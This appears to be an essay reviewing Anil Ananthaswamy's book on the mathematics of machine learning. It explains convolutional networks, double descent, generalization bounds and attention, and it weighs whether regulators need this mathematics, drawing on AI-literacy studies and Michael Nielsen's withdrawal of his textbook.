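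A function that needs an enormous number of neurons in one hidden layer may need far fewer in several. But someone could also read the theorem as a reason to stop at one layer, which would explain the title of the chapter about Cybenko, "The Man Who Set Back Deep Learning (Not Really)".

### Networks for pictures

An ordinary layer connects every neuron to every pixel. For a 100-by-100-pixel image, a hidden layer of 10,000 neurons needs 100 million weights, and it must learn to detect the same edge separately in each part of the image. A convolutional network, which Yann LeCun and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, slides one small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image.

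The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. On the row 0, 0, 255, 255, it gives 0, 255, 0, so it responds only where black meets white. If the edge moves, the response moves with it. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights however large the picture is, and the network learns them through backpropagation. Many networks then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small patch, so a slight shift in the picture matters less. People still have to choose the number and size of the filters and layers, and Ananthaswamy calls finding good values "an art unto itself".

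He told Keating that these networks "went nowhere" for years because they lacked data and computing power. That is a little harsh, since banks used one to read cheques in the 1990s, but support vector machines were more popular. The internet later supplied millions of pictures, and graphics chips designed for video games supplied the computing power. These chips do thousands of small calculations at once, which suits neural networks because each layer multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each entry of the result can be calculated independently.

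AlexNet combined all this in 2012 and won the field's main annual image-recognition contest. It had about 60 million weights and learned from roughly 1.2 million labelled pictures, or about 50 weights per picture. According to statistics textbooks, a model with so many weights per picture should have failed.

### Too many weights, and it works

In the classical view, a model with too few weights misses real patterns and one with too many learns the accidents of its training data, so the best model is somewhere in between. Ananthaswamy reported in Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* (2021) that this view conflicts with practice. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had found that nothing in the training made large networks incapable of overfitting. When the researchers gave the training pictures random labels, the networks memorized them, which is useless for new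 pictures. The same networks generalized well when trained in the same way on the true labels.

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) put the old and new findings on one curve. As a model grows, its error on new data falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict. The error peaks around the size at which the model is just large enough to fit all its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. The paper named this shape "double descent". Ananthaswamy adapted the curve for his last chapter.

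A small linear model shows how extra weights can help. Suppose it has one training example, with an input of 0.1 and a target of 1. A model with one weight fits the example only if that weight is 10, so an error of 0.1 in a new input shifts the prediction by 1. Adding a second input, which equals 1 in the example, allows infinitely many pairs of weights to fit exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the pair with the smallest length, about (0.10, 0.99), because every update adds a multiple of the example's own inputs. The same error of 0.1 in the first input now shifts the prediction by only about 0.01. This is an improvement only if the true pattern suits small weights, and the larger model is wrong if the target is actually ten times the first input.

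Researchers had observed the double descent curve before it had that name, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work from 1989 onwards. The curve also occurs outside neural networks. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found that kernel methods can also fit their training data exactly and still generalize. Ananthaswamy made the same point to Keating, adding that earlier researchers saw hints of this behaviour but did not pursue them.

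The chapter also covers grokking, which OpenAI researchers came across in 2020. A network that groks fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only after much more training. Grokking is easily confused with double descent, which usually describes what happens as models get larger rather than as a single model trains for longer.

### How much theory can explain by 2026

Wilson denies that any of this requires a new theory of generalization. He argues that a model can be as flexible as one likes, provided that it is biased toward simple solutions among those that fit. His example is a polynomial with powers up to 150, trained with a penalty that grows with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the high powers only when the data can't be fit without them. It can even fit pure noise, as Zhang's networks did.

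An old type of bound puts this in numbers. Suppose that a trained classifier can be compressed to C bits, using a code fixed before anyone saw the data, and that n is the number of independent training examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new data exceeds its training error by at most roughly

√(C × 0.69 / 2n).

With a million examples and 10,000 bits, this is about 6 percentage points. For 60 million weights stored at 32 bits each, it is about 2,600 points, which guarantees nothing. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. Wilson cites a bound of this type for a network with millions of weights, which limits the error to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of picture. Guessing would give an error of 90%.

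This explains how a model with more weights than examples can generalize, but not why training finds compressible solutions. Wilson suggests that in larger networks, simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to reach one. But he says it is an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased toward simple solutions.

The most complete proofs are for an idealized case. Around 2018, Arthur Jacot and others showed that if the layers are infinitely wide and the starting weights are suitably chosen, each weight hardly changes during training and the network is equivalent to a kernel machine. The error then forms a bowl again, and gradient descent reaches the bottom. But such a network never learns new features, such as edge detectors, and most tasks require learning new features.

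Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept that networks favour simple functions and want to know how training produces this preference. They say there is still "no unified scientific framework", but they see one emerging, modelled on physics. Part of their evidence is that theorists worked out how the step size should change with a network's width, which lets engineers tune a small model and reuse the setting on a large one. But the theory concerns networks of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at real sizes.

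*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory, still lists among its open problems an account of generalization based on what a network has learned. So Ananthaswamy was right to tell Keating in December 2025 that there was no consensus. He mentioned the idea that large networks may in effect prune themselves during training. Zhang's experiment doesn't rule that out, because training can favor simple solutions even in a network that is able to memorize noise.

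The prologue goes further, comparing the situation to the experiments that overturned classical physics. That comparison is too dramatic, because large networks refuted only a rule of thumb about counting weights, and some of the theory that accommodates them is decades old. Readers can easily take the stronger message from the book. Soh Kam Yung, in *A mathematical look at how machines learn and make decisions*, concludes that machines now have abilities that theory "cannot account for". More accurately, theorists can explain how such generalization is possible, but usually cannot predict from a network's design and data how well it will generalize.

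### The hurried last decade, and the afterword

On Goodreads, a reader called Brad complains that the book "quickly flies through the last decade" and mentions word2vec, an influential method for turning words into vectors, only in passing. Another reader, Vinayak Hegde, found its treatment of language models thinner than its treatment of older methods. They have a point, since convolutional networks, the puzzle of overfitting and the epilogue together fill 85 of about 430 pages, and the epilogue covers ChatGPT briefly. The book's early start is a better excuse for the lack of chatbots than for the lack of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The gap is more noticeable because the subtitle includes the words "modern AI".

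The paperback's afterword tries to fill this gap and, according to Penguin Random House, also points to future directions for the technology. Ananthaswamy explained to Carroll how a network predicts the missing last word of "The dog ate my homework". The network turns each of the four remaining words into a vector and predicts the next word from the last vector, the one for "my". Almost anything could follow "my" on its own, so a step called attention mixes information from the other words into that vector.

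To do this, the network multiplies the word vectors by learned matrices and takes dot products, which give each word a score for its relevance to "my". Suppose the scores are 0 for "the", 2 for "dog", 1 for "ate" and 0 for "my" itself. Raising e, about 2.718, to these powers gives 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 8%, 61%, 22% and 8%. The network blends information from the four words in these proportions and adds the result to the vector for "my". After many such layers, that vector holds enough context to make "homework" a likely prediction.

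At first the weights are random and the prediction is wrong. The network gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and training compares these with the correct values, 1 for "homework" and 0 for every other word. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights, as it did in 1986. A hardback reader who has followed the chapters on vectors, matrices and backpropagation therefore has nearly all the mathematics, and lacks mainly the attention step. Carroll, who had tried and failed to understand transformers before, told Ananthaswamy that he now understood them for the first time.

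## Do people need the mathematics to judge AI?

Learning algorithms already help decide who gets a mortgage, who gets bail and whether a tumour is cancerous. In the prologue, Ananthaswamy concludes that society cannot leave decisions about building and deploying AI "solely to its practitioners". He calls the technology extremely useful but "potentially threatening". Regulating it effectively, he argues, requires teachers, politicians, policymakers, science communicators and even interested consumers to learn the basics of its mathematics.

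The case for giving outsiders a say in AI, which few people would dispute, doesn't by itself show that they need calculus. Ananthaswamy connects the two in *How Did We Get Here?* by arguing that regulators need to understand the source of AI's power and its limitations, and that "the key to such insights lies in math". He does not ask this of everyone, and he asks only for the mathematics needed to understand AI. For people who design systems, he gave Rangaswami a longer list that includes convex optimization, information theory and graph theory.

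### The risks he has in mind

Ananthaswamy doesn't specify the threat in the prologue, but he was more specific with Rangaswami in April 2025. He expects AI to enter almost everything people do, faster and on a larger scale than any earlier technology, and he thinks bad actors can misuse it more easily, for example to make deepfakes. He also expects job losses in basic coding, simple manual work and cognitive tasks that are easy to automate. He warns that deep networks are black boxes, which makes it harder to ensure any safety that relies on interpreting them. Only this last concern has much to do with the mathematics, which a politician doesn't need in order to understand the danger of deepfakes.

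Ananthaswamy has said little about AI escaping human control. Carroll mentions fears of a superintelligent takeover when he introduces their conversation, but the two never discuss risk or regulation. Ananthaswamy came closer to the subject in his December 2025 conversation with Keating, where he imagined machines that predict their own internal state and get it wrong. He said such a machine would be "hallucinating about itself", and that he didn't want to imagine where that would go.

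Keating also asked whether the success of language models could crowd out something better, much as the QWERTY keyboard, which was meant to stop typewriter keys from jamming, is still used on computers. Ananthaswamy agreed that this was happening. He thinks the money going into ever larger language models has probably held back research on systems that learn from fewer examples or use less energy. He is less worried about the dominance of graphics chips, because other learning methods will also need to multiply matrices.

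Spiking networks are one of the alternatives. Their neurons fire only occasionally, as biological neurons do, so they need little power on specially designed chips. Ananthaswamy explained to Siegel that backpropagation doesn't work on them directly because spikes depend on a sharp threshold, which was also the obstacle with early artificial neurons. Researchers have found approximate gradients that get around this. The mathematics therefore explains why spiking networks are hard to train, but funding records, which Ananthaswamy didn't cite, would be better evidence of whether language models have deprived them of money.

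### What the mathematics can show

Ananthaswamy's most useful warning is about data unlike the training data. Besides the face generator trained on only one ethnic group, he gave Carroll a simpler example. A perceptron that has learned to separate cats from dogs will classify a horse as one or the other, depending on which side of the boundary its picture falls on.

A model can give a high score to an input unlike any in its training data. In the earlier example, a perceptron learned the weights (1, −1) from the points (2, 1) and (1, 2). These weights give (2, 1) a score of 1 and (100, 2) a score of 98, although (100, 2) resembles neither training point. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system should therefore ask whether the training data included patients like its own, even if the system reports high confidence.

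Accuracy figures can hide the same problem. Suppose 90% of the faces in a test come from one group, for which a system's error rate is 1%, and 10% come from another, for which it is 30%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, so the seller can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy. To discover the problem, a buyer needs to understand percentages and ask who was in the test, but doesn't need to understand vectors.

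Ananthaswamy's other strong example is false answers from chatbots. He told Keating that anyone who looks at the mathematics will find them unsurprising. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives Canberra a probability of 70%, Sydney 25% and all other words combined 5%. If it samples from these probabilities, it is wrong 30% of the time. Always choosing the most likely word would fix this example, but if Sydney had the highest probability, the model would be wrong every time. Ananthaswamy dislikes the word "hallucination" because it suggests a malfunction, when the same procedure produces both true and false answers.

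The mathematics doesn't show how often a model will be wrong. If each word has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 100-word answer is entirely right only 37% of the time. If the chance is 99.99% per word, the answer is entirely right 99% of the time. Only measurement can show which figure is closer to a model's actual accuracy. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, since a model can correct an earlier mistake later in the answer.

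### How his own judgements have fared

Ananthaswamy knows this mathematics much better than most of the politicians he wants to teach, so his own judgements are a fair test of his claim. In 2024 he told Siegel that language models don't generalize to questions outside their training distribution, the range of data from which their examples came, and that they can fail at simple mathematics and reasoning because they are designed and trained to model correlations. Siegel had asked about the smallest integer whose square lies between 15 and 26, which is −5, and said that models were practically guaranteed to get it wrong. Ananthaswamy said it was an open question whether bigger models would do better.

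Some of the evidence in Ananthaswamy's Quanta Magazine article *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) comes from measurements. In early 2023, Nouha Dziri's team asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of numbers. It got 59% right when both numbers had three digits and 4% when both had four. The team then trained the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit. It did very well on problems like those it had trained on, but got only 2% right on four-digit by three-digit ones.

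The article also covered theorems about tasks that transformers cannot solve. To give the birth date of Chopin's father, for example, a model has to combine two facts: who the father was and when he was born. Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer cannot solve such tasks if it has too few weights for the number of bits needed to represent the questions. In December 2024, Peng and others proved that transformers with many layers also cannot solve certain complicated tasks of this kind.

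These theorems mean that every model has some problem too large for it, not that any one problem is too large for every model. Peng said that larger models can solve much harder problems. The same article describes a further proof that a transformer can in principle solve a wider class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps. People have similar limits. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but most can do it on paper. So Quanta Magazine was offering an interpretation, not stating a theorem, when it described such techniques as merely extending "more sophisticated pattern matching".

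Ananthaswamy kept to this view through 2025, although in July he reported on AI that designs better physics experiments than human physicists do. In November he told Carroll that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to general intelligence, and that the field was two or three breakthroughs away from something transformative. He said it would be "impossible at this point" for a model that knew only the physics of 1915 and earlier to discover relativity. In December he told Keating that language models "can't generalize the way we do". People learn an abstraction in one field and use it in another, and they keep learning, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed after training.

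In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The science writer Philip Ball called it "the 'big one'".

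| Ananthaswamy's judgement | What the mathematics supports | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guarantees that a language model's answer is correct | All of it | Still true |
| Models can fail at simple reasoning | Predicting words does not ensure valid reasoning | True of particular answers, but a poor guide to what models can achieve |
| Models do not generalize outside their training distribution | Guarantees about new data no longer apply there | Too strong |
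| Models cannot generalize as people do | Little, since it compares them with brains that nobody fully understands | Disputed |
| A model could not discover relativity from earlier physics | Nothing directly | The proof doesn't test it, because mathematicians had already stated the problem |

Ananthaswamy's mistake about generalization was to treat the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. A theorem that guarantees good performance on data from the same source as the training data doesn't cover other data, where a model may do badly or well. It is also hard to say what lies outside the distribution when the training data include much of the internet. For example, the training data couldn't include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one, but the model could learn from a great deal of related mathematics.

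The lack of a guarantee also matters less when something else can check the answer. Suppose each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of success. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is about 99%, and a proof checker can identify it. Someone who had learned from Ananthaswamy that models offer no certainty would have had good reason to demand such checks, but would have been wrong to infer that models could never solve a famous problem.

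The proof doesn't show whether models generalize as people do, because Alpöge guided the approach and a system can be brilliant at one task and poor at a similar one. Melanie Mitchell describes this unevenness in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, and quotes Ilya Sutskever's view that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever has known this mathematics since he was an undergraduate, but his view is also based on observing models.

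Readers can make the same leap. After reading the book, Hodgson thought it "evident" that machines were far from human-like intelligence. But a system with simple parts can still be complex, just as people can do algebra even though examining a single brain cell wouldn't suggest it.

### Can regulators manage without it?

Doctors used anaesthetics safely for generations without knowing exactly how they worked. Drug regulators rely on trials, reports of harm and what manufacturers must disclose. AI regulators can do much the same, and may have to. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. His team has access to the weights and knows far more mathematics than the book teaches. The book explains how training changes weights, but not what a trillion trained weights do. Ananthaswamy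 concedes in the prologue that simple mathematics cannot explain everything large models do.

Regulators need some mathematics to interpret safety tests, and the book's chapter on probability is more useful for this than its chapter on backpropagation. Suppose a system passes 300 tests without a failure. A system that fails 1% of the time would do this with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

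Occasionally a law does depend on the details of training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each piece of text, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. The formula doesn't measure how well the model performs, so a better training method could produce a more capable model that stays below the threshold.

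Politicians can hire people to do these sums, as they do for pensions and bridges. They therefore don't need to learn the mathematics themselves, but hiring experts doesn't resolve Ananthaswamy's concern about who holds the knowledge. If nearly everyone who understands AI works for the companies that build it, the advisers will be practitioners too. Independent experts would help, although they won't always agree. Ananthaswamy told Siegel that some researchers thought language models could never reason reliably, while others expected scale to solve some of the problems.

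### A textbook withdrawn

Spreading the mathematics could also help people build dangerous systems. Nielsen (2026) gave this as his reason for taking down *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, an online textbook he wrote between 2011 and 2015. It taught readers to program a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In November 2026 he replaced it with a statement accusing the leading AI companies of knowingly endangering humanity. He did not want to help train people for that work, "even in a very small way".

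Nielsen worries less about machines escaping control than about advanced AI rapidly uncovering technologies that are cheap, catastrophic and hard to defend against, whoever uses them. He notes that a match costs about a cent, while protection against fire costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If AI made technology advance 100 times faster, a century's worth of such problems could arrive in one year, before institutions could adapt. He therefore thinks that making individual models obedient cannot solve the problem, and that it also speeds up development by making the models easier to sell.

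To evaluate this argument, someone would need to know about weapons, institutions and the speed of research. The mathematics in Nielsen's textbook would hardly help. Nielsen understood it well enough to teach it, yet he expected human-level AI to be many decades away.

Nielsen also discusses a calculation that people at AI companies use to defend their work. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so a more careful company that reduces the chance to 9% saves 80 million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, but Nielsen objects to the assumption that joining the race reduces the risk, which he thinks the companies have not shown.

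Ananthaswamy could reply that his book teaches people to understand AI rather than design it. The distinction is real but not sharp, since he built a network before he learned the theory. A stronger reply is that withdrawing one textbook achieves little. The Cornell lectures that drew Ananthaswamy into the subject were still online in 2025, and the companies can recruit from many universities. Outsiders have fewer ways to learn, so they may lose more than the companies when a clear, free explanation disappears.

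### What studies of AI literacy have found

Researchers have begun to test whether knowing more about AI changes how people treat it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. This finding surprised many people. All 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurer would have aimed AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

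In one study by Tully and colleagues, 234 students took a 25-question test and then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments. Students who got ten more answers right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In another study, people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable and feared it less, but were still less interested in using it. Tully and colleagues attribute this to AI seeming less magical to people who know more about it. Someone who doesn't know how a program can judge a joke without a sense of humour is more likely to feel awe, and to want to use it.

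The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it. This could mean that knowledge makes people more discriminating, which would support Ananthaswamy. But Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, not whether people chose well, and they compared people who already differed in knowledge. Their test for the students covered where companies use AI, good practice, regulation and technical concepts, so it wasn't a test of mathematics.

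*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) comes closer to Ananthaswamy's proposal, because its participants learned how training works by playing the part of a language model. Their average score for data literacy was 5.51, against 4.41 in a control group, and they also scored higher on understanding AI concepts. On recognizing AI persuasion, the two groups scored 5.53 and 5.42, a difference that could easily be chance, so learning how the model works did not clearly make people feel better able to spot its influence.

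Results from classroom studies conflict. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a study that found the opposite, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025).

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) surveyed about 380 undergraduate writers and found that those who depended on language models had more confidence in their abilities. This link was weaker among students with higher AI literacy, but the difference explained less than 1% of the variation in confidence. The link between heavy use and believing that the models made their work more original was stronger among students with higher literacy, so literacy did not simply make them more sceptical.

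European law already treats AI literacy as a duty, but without mentioning the mathematics Ananthaswamy has in mind. Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, required organizations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about AI for their roles. The Act defines this literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way, and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on organizations with one on itself and national governments to encourage such training, again without mentioning mathematics.
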